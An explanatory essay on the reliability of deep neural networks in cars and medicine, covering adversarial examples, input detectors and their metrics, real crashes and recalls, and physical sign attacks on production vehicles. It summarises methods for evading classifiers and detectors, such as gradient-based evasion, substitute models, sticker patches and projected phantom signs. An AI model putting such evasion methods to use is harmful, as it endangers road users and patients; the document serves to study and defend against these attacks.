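# Reliability of deep neural networks in high-risk applications, and what detecting malicious inputs adds to it

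## Neural networks in high-risk uses, and the case for detecting malicious inputs

A deep neural network is a function with many layers of adjustable numbers. Engineers fit those numbers to examples so that the function maps an input, such as a camera image, to an output, such as the label "stop sign". Developers want to use these networks in high-risk applications, where a wrong output can kill or injure someone, such as in cars, hospitals and aircraft. Adoption there has been slow, partly because the networks fail in ways that are hard to predict.

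One proposed safeguard is a detector, a component that checks each input for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious ones before anything acts on the network's answer. Whether a detector makes the whole system more reliable depends on several separate claims, and stating them precisely requires some vocabulary.

### From pixels to a label

An image reaches the network as a long list of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes how each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies every input number by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The unit then applies a fixed rule to the sum. The most popular rule, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the survey's toy network, the inputs 0 and 1 produce the sums 1, −2 and 1. ReLU turns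 these into 1, 0 and 1, which become the inputs to the next layer. The last layer holds one number per possible label, and the label with the largest number is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers match the examples.

The numbers in the last layer can be of any size, so most designs convert them into something that looks like probabilities. The usual conversion, softmax, raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total:

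s_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three labels into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the confidence score. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) defines a network as perfectly calibrated if its confidence equals its accuracy. For example, 67% of the answers such a network gives with a confidence of 0.67 are right. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee this. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) compared an early image network with a more accurate modern one and found that only the modern one's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

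### What a test score leaves out

Developers normally report accuracy on a test set, a batch of examples from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. A score of 99% means that the network correctly labels 99 in 100 inputs of that sort. Because this is an average, it can hide poor accuracy on some kinds of input.

Rare failures barely affect a system's average performance, and random testing is unlikely to find them. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure. Deliberately altered inputs are a worse problem, because an attacker does not choose them at random. A few hundred or a few thousand samples are enough to estimate average performance, but estimating worst-case performance means searching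 through every alteration the attacker could make. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding an exact answer usually takes too much computation to be feasible.

It therefore helps to distinguish failures that happen by themselves from failures that somebody causes. The most common worry about the first kind is distribution shift, where inputs in use stop resembling the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, list some ordinary reasons for it: no training set covers every situation, sensors break, and the world changes. An ordinary network still labels every input, however strange, and often with high confidence. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), most models are slightly overconfident on familiar data and tend to become more so as the data move away from what they were trained on. Hein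 and colleagues proved that ReLU networks are overconfident on inputs far from the training data, as reported in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021). So the confidence score is a poor warning when inputs are unlike the training data, which is when a warning would be most useful.

The two main ways to attack a system are to alter its inputs while it is running and to poison its training data. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger in the input later sets off. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, notes that the two attacks require different access at different times, and warns against comparing their success rates.

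A monitor that flags strange images might help against both a dirty lens and a doctored road sign, but success with the lens doesn't show that it will catch the sign, because an attacker can study the monitor and try again. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on systems that predict how their surroundings will change, explicitly states that evidence that a defense works against random corruption is not evidence that it works against an attacker who adapts.

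### Reliability, safety, security and availability

Computer engineers had terms for most of this long before deep learning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". It also gives a more practical definition, the ability to avoid unacceptably frequent or severe failures. Dependability includes reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service) and safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment). Security overlaps with these attributes, combining availability for authorised users with confidentiality and protection against unauthorised changes to the system.

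These attributes can conflict. A car that stops whenever its camera image looks odd may be very safe but almost never available. A scan reader that always answers is available, but if one answer in fifty is wrong, it is not very reliable. A detector gives up some availability for some safety every time it rejects an input, so the claim that detectors improve dependability is ambiguous until someone specifies which attribute improves and how much of another is lost in exchange.

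Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, an error is the resulting bad state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the system's service goes wrong. An external fault can do harm only if the system already contains a vulnerability. When someone doctors a stop sign and a car's neural network mislabels it, the doctoring is an external, malicious fault, the network's sensitivity to it is the vulnerability, and the wrong label is the error. The failure occurs when the car drives through the junction without stopping. A detector is a form of fault tolerance because it is meant to stop an error from becoming a failure, but it does not remove the vulnerability.

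### Adversarial examples

The standard name for an input that someone has altered to fool a network is an adversarial example. Take an input x with true label y, a way d of measuring the distance between two inputs, and a limit ε on how far the attacker may go. An adversarial example is then an input x′ such that

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where f(x′) is the label that the network gives. Some authors also require that the network label the original x correctly.

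The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. Under the common L∞ distance, ε limits the change to each colour value, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L0 distance counts how many values changed, regardless of how much. Both are proxies for the condition people care about, that a human would still give x′ the same label as x. Huang and colleagues include that condition in their definition. They also remark that the name "adversarial example" is a historical accident, since a human and a network can disagree without an adversary, as when rain changes a steering decision. Carlini and colleagues reserve the term for inputs that somebody designs to force an error.

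Real attackers do not have to keep their changes within ε. Someone disguising a malicious program needs it to keep working, but may otherwise change as much of it as they like. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-distance limits do not match real threats well, but defend them as a useful minimum because a network that fails under these tight limits will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

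Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with innocent ones when *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gave a general method for evading classifiers. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and uses the same calculus that trains a network to find the small change that would most lower the classifier's "malicious" score. The attacker repeats this step, pulling the sample back whenever it strays beyond a maximum distance from the original. An optional term draws the sample towards regions full of legitimate examples, so that it resembles them as well as being classified as harmless. This is a problem for any detector that works by spotting unusual inputs.

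The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. Changes that a person would struggle to see made a leading image network label a whole series of pictures "ostrich". On handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make them hardly readable still left the network right about half the time. Changes found by the search made it wrong every time, with less than a tenth of that distortion. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) inferred that even classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the true concepts behind the labels.

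### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the network and all its weights. A black-box attacker does not, but in many studies can send queries and see the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds the terms grey-box, for the cases in between, and no-box, for an attacker with neither knowledge of the network nor direct access to it.

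Hiding a network's details from attackers gives it only limited protection. Szegedy and colleagues found that altered images made for one network often fooled another, even one trained on different examples. Biggio and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this kind of similarity between models by gathering comparable data, training a substitute model, and working out the attack on the substitute. Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the defence works and to keep secret only things that are easy to replace, such as a key.

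An attacker may know every weight of the classifier without knowing that a detector screens its inputs. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to get past it as well as the classifier. Carlini and colleagues consider stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum, which in no way suggests that the defence will stop other attackers. Researchers who report a detection rate therefore need to state which kind of attacker they measured it against.

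### Detectors and how to score them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) formally defines a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". The combined system succeeds on an untouched input x if it labels x correctly and, for every x′ within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Rejecting an untouched input counts as a mistake, so a detector that rejects everything fails.

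Classifiers that can abstain go back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that Chow's rule rejects an input whenever the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold. Chow was concerned with ambiguous inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish this from novelty rejection, which rejects inputs that are too unlike the training data, and they place adversarial examples under novelty. A classifier could also aim to reject any input it would get wrong, whatever the reason. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) argues that rejecting likely mistakes makes more sense than rejecting everything that shows signs of tampering, because networks trained to resist attack label many altered inputs correctly.

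Most detectors produce a suspicion score and reject when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that a tester runs 100 malicious and 1,000 legitimate inputs through a detector at two thresholds, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Malicious: rejected | Malicious: let through | Legitimate: rejected | Legitimate: let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 950 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 990 |

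The detection rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it rejects. These rates are 90% and 5% at the lower threshold, and 70% and 1% at the higher one. Neither pair is better in itself, and a detection rate is almost meaningless without its false alarm rate.

Researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds, so that they don't have to choose one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. If two malicious inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the malicious input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5,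 and a perfect detector gives 1. However, the area includes thresholds with false alarm rates that no hospital or carmaker would accept.

### The argument for detectors

Echeberria-Barrio, Gorricho and colleagues (2024) describe a typical concern in *NeuralSentinel*, that attackers who target a model in a hospital or a power plant can skew its predictions and, through them, the decisions of the people who rely on it. Their tool lets staff attack and defend a model before they trust it. One of its defences works somewhat like a detector, recording past inputs to spot the runs of similar queries that attacks often need. Detection has also appealed to researchers because, as Tramèr notes, they have largely considered it easier than labelling inputs correctly despite an attack.

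Spelled out, the argument that detectors make a high-risk system more dependable needs four premises:

1. Malicious inputs cause failures that matter.
2. Detectors catch those inputs.
3. Rejecting an input leads to a safe outcome.
4. The cost of false alarms is bearable.

It needs all of them at once. Even a flawless detector does not make a car safer if the car has no safe way to respond when the detector rejects an input.

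Accident records, incident reports and tests in which researchers attack real vehicles can help show whether malicious inputs cause serious failures outside the laboratory. Carlini and colleagues, who have done as much as anyone to publicise adversarial examples, admit in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. A vandal can also take down a stop sign instead of altering it to fool the network. The share of serious failures caused by attacks limits what a detector can achieve. If attacks account for 1% of a system's serious failures, a perfect detector of attacks removes at most 1%, unless it also catches other strange inputs.

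Laboratory experiments are the main evidence on whether detectors catch malicious inputs, and their strength as evidence depends mostly on whether the attacker in the experiment was adaptive. Mathematical proofs are also relevant because they can show what a detector would have to achieve to work against every attack within a given ε.

Tramèr's formal criterion counts every rejection of an altered input as a success, so it is easy to overlook whether rejecting is safe. A car that braked hard on a motorway every time it was shown an altered sign would score perfectly, even though the braking could cause a crash. After a rejection, the system needs a fallback, such as slowing down, going around for another landing attempt or passing the case to a doctor. Only studies of complete systems can show whether the fallback works. An attacker may even prefer rejection, because someone who can trigger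 the detector at will can shut down the service without fooling the network.

A false alarm rate that looks low in a table can still cause frequent interruptions in operation. If a camera delivers ten images a second to a detector with a 1% false alarm rate, the detector would wrongly reject one image every ten seconds on average. In a radiology department, the same rate would send one extra scan in a hundred to a person, which might be acceptable. Reliability statistics can convert such rates into expected numbers of failures and interruptions, but how many are acceptable is a judgement, and the evidence for it comes from what practitioners report and what regulators require.

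## Failures recorded in systems already in use

Driving is a good place to check whether attackers are already causing serious failures in deployed networks, because US regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles and federal investigators publish long accounts of the worst ones. In the best-known cases, automated vehicles misclassified a pedestrian, caused harm while trying to pull over, and repeatedly had trouble with school buses. Investigators traced none of these cases to an altered input.

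### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 100 metres away.

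The self-driving Uber SUV's system first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle. Lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, then classified her as "other", and for more than a second the label switched between "vehicle" and "other". It became "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It therefore repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system recognised a bicycle moving into its path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely.

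Uber had also programmed the car to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the car checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking too. The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

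Deep networks typically label objects from camera and lidar data, and in the Uber crash the labels were wrong and unstable. Those errors led to a death only in combination with a rule about discarding history, a braking policy and a distracted operator. The system reported no sensor faults. A detector of malicious inputs would have had nothing to detect, because the input was a real woman with a bicycle. A broader runtime monitor, which checks a network's outputs as well as its inputs, might have detected the changing labels, but it would then have had to trigger an emergency response, which Uber had already weakened to avoid false alarms.

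Before the fatal crash, Uber's test vehicles had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, most of them minor rear-end collisions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her as well, then dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

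Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first collision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. After the impact, Fox Business reports, the software failed to detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her and got the car's own position wrong. CarExpert's *GM's driverless car division admits failings after pedestrian collision* explains that the car classified the impact as a side-on collision and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

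Engineers design pulling over as a fallback for when something has gone wrong, and in this case the car dragged the woman while pulling over. Again, there was no doctored input to detect. If a detector had raised an alarm at that moment and the car had responded by pulling over, the woman would have been no better off.

The aftermath also shows how much the public record depends on the company involved. Cruise acknowledges that California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the regulator, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the next morning. Exponent's findings became public alongside a review by a law firm that Cruise had also hired. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the law firm's clients included General Motors, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal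 discussions at length but none of General Motors'.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had driven past stopped school buses that had their lights flashing. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up buses, so a car waiting for a school bus could treat itself as being in the way and drive on. Waymo said that the sensors worked throughout, so the failure was in the software's response to a bus it had already detected.

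Waymo's first fix for its vehicles' school bus safety violations may not have been enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

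Other recalls followed during 2026:

- In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) traces this to an empty car that met deep water on a 40 mph road.
- In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents of driving into closed freeway construction zones, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports.
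- In November, it issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) adds that California had just barred Waymo from its freeways.

These descriptions cover only the cars' behaviour, so they don't establish whether a neural network or a hand-written rule was at fault. None of them mentions tampering, and a malicious-input detector would not have helped with any of the faults as described. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes could conceivably have flagged a closed lane. It would have helped less in the flood case, because the recall concerns what the cars did after detecting the water.

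NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to Motor1, Waymo says the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Nothing reported so far suggests that anyone interfered with the car's inputs.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo's record looks much better when judged by how often its cars crash than by a list of failures. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found that the rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% below the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. It found no crash type in which Waymo was significantly worse.

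That study comes from Waymo's own research programme. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Companies must report even trivial scrapes, whereas human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read hundreds of crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

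Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The comparison excludes freeways, where problems led to several of the 2026 recalls, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

The size of the advantage depends a good deal on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The resulting reduction in injury crashes is 90% for Waymo and about 76% for Teoh and colleagues. It is hard to say which is more accurate, but both are large.

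These figures also roughly limit how many of the crashes attacks could have caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. If somebody had fooled a network into causing a crash, it would probably be among those ten. But an attack could also make a car brake for no reason and get hit from behind, and a reader of the crash description might well blame the other driver.

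### Retinal screening in Thailand

Medicine has no equivalent of crashes per mile, but one study closely examined what happens when a deployed system rejects inputs. Google developed a deep network that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who ran it.

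Over the first six months, the system did not grade 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) because they fell below its quality standard. Poor lighting was a major reason, since many clinics had no room they could properly darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected slightly blurred images that they could read themselves.

When the system refused an image, the patient was usually referred to a hospital specialist, which for some patients involved a long journey and time off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the accompanying study because they thought it would cause needless hardship. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

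The quality check worked as its designers intended, but the clinics still had to deal with the 21% of images it refused. This is good evidence of the burden that rejecting inputs creates, although 21% is not the false alarm rate of a malicious-input detector, since nobody was attacking these clinics and some of the refused images really were unusable. A tampering detector would have added more refusals without, as far as the study shows, preventing any errors.

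### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by loss or delay of function.

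That pattern looks like ordinary product failure. But the study is weak evidence of how often deep networks fail, because the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices also includes older methods, and a recall may concern some other part of the device. The study also has no count of scans or patients, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Shortcut learning

Some errors are hard to spot because the network does very well in testing. In shortcut learning, a network learns a pattern that predicts the right answer in its training data for reasons unrelated to the task.

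*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines deep networks trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images in such training sets often came from different hospitals or collections, so a network could score well by learning where an image came from, without learning much about lungs. The researchers' networks performed nearly perfectly on held-out images from the same sources, but their performance fell sharply on images from elsewhere.

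The researchers then looked for the features the networks relied on. Maps of the most influential pixels highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark left and right. The researchers also used a second network to make X-rays look more typical of the positive or the negative group, and some of the changes affected those same markers.

A malicious-input detector cannot fix this, since the X-rays that trigger the error are genuine. An out-of-distribution detector might flag a new hospital's images as different, but it could then reject most of that hospital's scans. It would also accept scans with a misleading marker that was common in the training data.

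### Confirmed attacks

Two public collections try to track harm and attacks involving AI. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm, largely from the press. MITRE ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and distinguishes real incidents from exercises by researchers.

Two of the clearest malicious-input incidents in ATLAS are frauds. In China, two people bought photographs of faces, turned them into videos and fed them to a tax office's face recognition system in place of live camera footage. They used the access to issue fake invoices worth about $77 million. In the United States, a man used wigs and false documents to get past an automated identity check and claim other people's unemployment benefits.

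Neither case involved a function that could injure anyone. Both also look quite different from the tiny perturbations used in most laboratory work. The Chinese fraudsters could replace the whole camera feed, so they did not need to change pixel values by 8/255. Checking that the video came from a real camera would have been a more direct defence than searching the image for adversarial noise. The well-documented attacks on vehicles are mostly tests staged by researchers, which are evidence that an attack can work but not that criminals use it.

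### What field records can miss

Both collections contain only what victims, journalists and researchers chose to disclose, so an absence of safety-critical attacks among the well-known cases is weak evidence that none has happened. Even ordinary road crashes often go unreported. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of all US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police.

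The records also lack the totals needed to calculate failure rates. No national rule requires operators of driverless cars to publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. An incident database cannot be used to calculate a rate either, because nobody knows how many inputs the systems in it handled without trouble.

An attack might also be mistaken for an ordinary error. Teoh and colleagues recorded the type of each crash and who contributed to it, but they had no category for tampering. Identifying an attack could require sensor recordings and a close look at the scene. For the Uber crash, the NTSB had detailed data and a playback of the sensor output, which provide far more information than a short crash description.

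Even if investigators had examined all 64 Waymo crashes in the preprint and ruled out tampering in every one, that result would be compatible with attacks causing nearly one such crash in 20. If attacks caused a share p of such crashes, the chance of seeing none in 64 independent crashes would be (1 − p)^64, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.6%.

The weakest part of that calculation is probably its assumption that future attackers will behave like past ones. Carlini and colleagues doubt that attackers have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars. The lack of a motive may explain much of why so few attacks are on record, but motives can change as fleets grow. The field evidence gives good reason to spend first on ordinary failures, such as unstable labels, bad fallbacks and unfamiliar roads, but it doesn't show how easily someone could deliberately cause a crash.

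## Attacks tested on real vehicles and robots

Researchers have attacked vehicles on test tracks, car park roofs and laboratory floors to find out how easily someone could deliberately make one fail. The results depend heavily on the target. An attack that fools a network labelling photographs may have no effect on a commercially sold car.

### The stop sign with stickers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Eykholt and colleagues, from the University of Washington and three other US universities, altered a stop sign. They released their study in 2017 and published it in 2018. According to Samuels (2017), their algorithm produced images that anyone with a colour printer could make and attach to a standard road sign. The press drew a broad conclusion, as in Inquirer Technology's *Automated cars get confused by vandalized street signs* (2017).

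The experiment fooled image classifiers in a white-box setting, not a commercial car, as *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) points out. The result was still important because some researchers had concluded that adversarial examples would stop working as the camera's distance from the sign, its viewing angle and the light changed in traffic.

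### One production car on a test track

Morgulis and colleagues at the car supplier Harman tested a production car without knowing anything about the network inside it. They used their own networks to make altered speed limit signs, put the signs up around a track in the Negev desert, and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h while recording the output of the car's sign reader.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. The team had selected these signs from about 1,500 candidates. It displayed the candidates on a television screen, kept roughly 100 that reliably fooled a second network from many viewpoints, and then chose by hand which to print. The 40% therefore shows that a patient attacker could find signs that worked on this car, but it is weak evidence of how often an altered sign would work without that preparation.

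The results also depend on the scoring. Morgulis and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car ignored the altered sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response. Freezing the sign reader for about a minute, an effect they hadn't expected, counted as a success.

### Four commercial cars

A test of one car provides little evidence about the rest of the market. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading US brands. They refer to the models only as C1 to C4, by agreement with the manufacturers. C1 could read only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gave five sign-reading functions to attack.

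The team stuck patches on real signs to try to hide them from the cars. They used three published methods whose inventors had shown that an attack made for one network could also fool others. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods. Their versions worked about as well as the published ones, or better, in the original settings, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

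The researchers prepared each attack on two public networks, which gave 30 combinations (3 methods × 2 networks × 5 functions). For each combination, they drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

The cars displayed every unaltered sign. In 28 of the 30 combinations, they also displayed the altered sign on all three runs. In the other two, both against C2's stop sign function, the attack succeeded on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on networks other than the one used to make the attack.

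Published success rates also poorly predicted which methods would work on these cars. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, fooled none of them, while one of the two successes came from the method with the lowest rate, 18.9%.

In announcing the work, UC Irvine (2025) emphasised that low-cost attacks can make signs undetectable to some vehicles and make non-existent signs appear to others. Both the announcement and the low average describe the research fairly, although the tests on commercial cars covered only attacks that hide signs. The average is useful for judging whether an attacker can fool whichever car happens to drive past. It offers little reassurance to the maker of C2, because that car's stop sign display failed every time under two different attacks.

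With only three runs per combination, a combination that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, using the usual 95% confidence level. The 28 unsuccessful combinations together provide much stronger evidence, because no successes in 84 independent runs would put their average success rate below about 3.5%.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because the figure counts all sales by five candidate brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four. They also measured only what the car displayed to the driver. If the dashboard doesn't show a stop sign, the sign reader has failed, but whether this leads to a crash depends on the driver and the car's other systems.

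### How remembering signs changes the odds

Attack results on networks and on cars may differ partly because some cars are designed to remember a sign until they pass its location. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 remembered the sign every time until they had passed that place, even after a full minute, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

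If a car remembers signs in this way, hiding one requires the attacker to fool the car at every moment when it could register the sign. Faking a sign takes only one success. Suppose there are n such moments and the attack works at each with probability p. Then

probability of hiding a sign = pⁿ

probability of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system checks for a sign at 20 independent moments, an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign at all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment fakes a sign at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

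Both formulas assume that the moments are independent, which is doubtful. Successive views of a sign look very similar, so a pattern that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If all 20 moments succeed or fail together, the probabilities return to 90% for hiding and 10% for faking, and the memory makes no difference. Real cars probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

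Wang and colleagues consider cases with two to five moments at which a car might memorise a sign, because the cars could do so within a second and a sign is typically in view for at least two to five seconds. If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time, because the attack must work at every moment. Faking a sign succeeds about 97% of the time, because the attack needs to work only once.

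They then used the same reasoning to re-score the three hiding methods against the networks that each method was designed to attack, at normal driving speeds:

| Hiding method | Average success per camera frame | Estimated success if the car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE's average success rate can mislead because the attack worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres of the sign but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. A car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have registered the sign before the attack became effective.

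Sign memory can't be the whole explanation for the low success rate on commercial cars. C1 has no such memory and none of the attacks fooled it, while C2 has one and was the only car that two attacks fooled. The cars' networks may differ too much from the public ones the team used to prepare the attacks. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as one potential major factor.

The asymmetry also affects defences, which can stop a hiding attack by restoring correct recognition at only one of those moments but must work at all of them to stop a faking attack. A detector with a fairly good detection rate per frame could therefore still let a fake sign through, if its misses are reasonably independent.

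### Signs that are not there

Attacks that fake an object have a stronger record on production cars than attacks that hide one. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University made Tesla's driver-assistance system stop without warning by briefly projecting images of road signs and pedestrians, according to Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots*. They later got the same effect by inserting a few frames of a road sign into the video on a roadside billboard. Both attacks used ordinary pictures rather than computed perturbations.

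*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign recognition systems classify as a particular sign. The paper reports a 97% success rate against the sign recognition systems of two leading production brands, and an average success rate of 83.3% in physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and sign types.

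This differs sharply from 6.67%, in the direction we would expect from sign memory. But the attack method changed as well as the goal, so the goal may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because two of the researchers worked on the study of four commercial cars.

Ma and colleagues also used the PASS evaluation platform to measure the effect on a whole driving system. Their fake signs triggered an unnecessary emergency stop every time, while earlier faking methods never did. So a system can resist many fake signs even if it is much easier to fool with a fake sign than by hiding a real one.

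### Written commands to vision-language models

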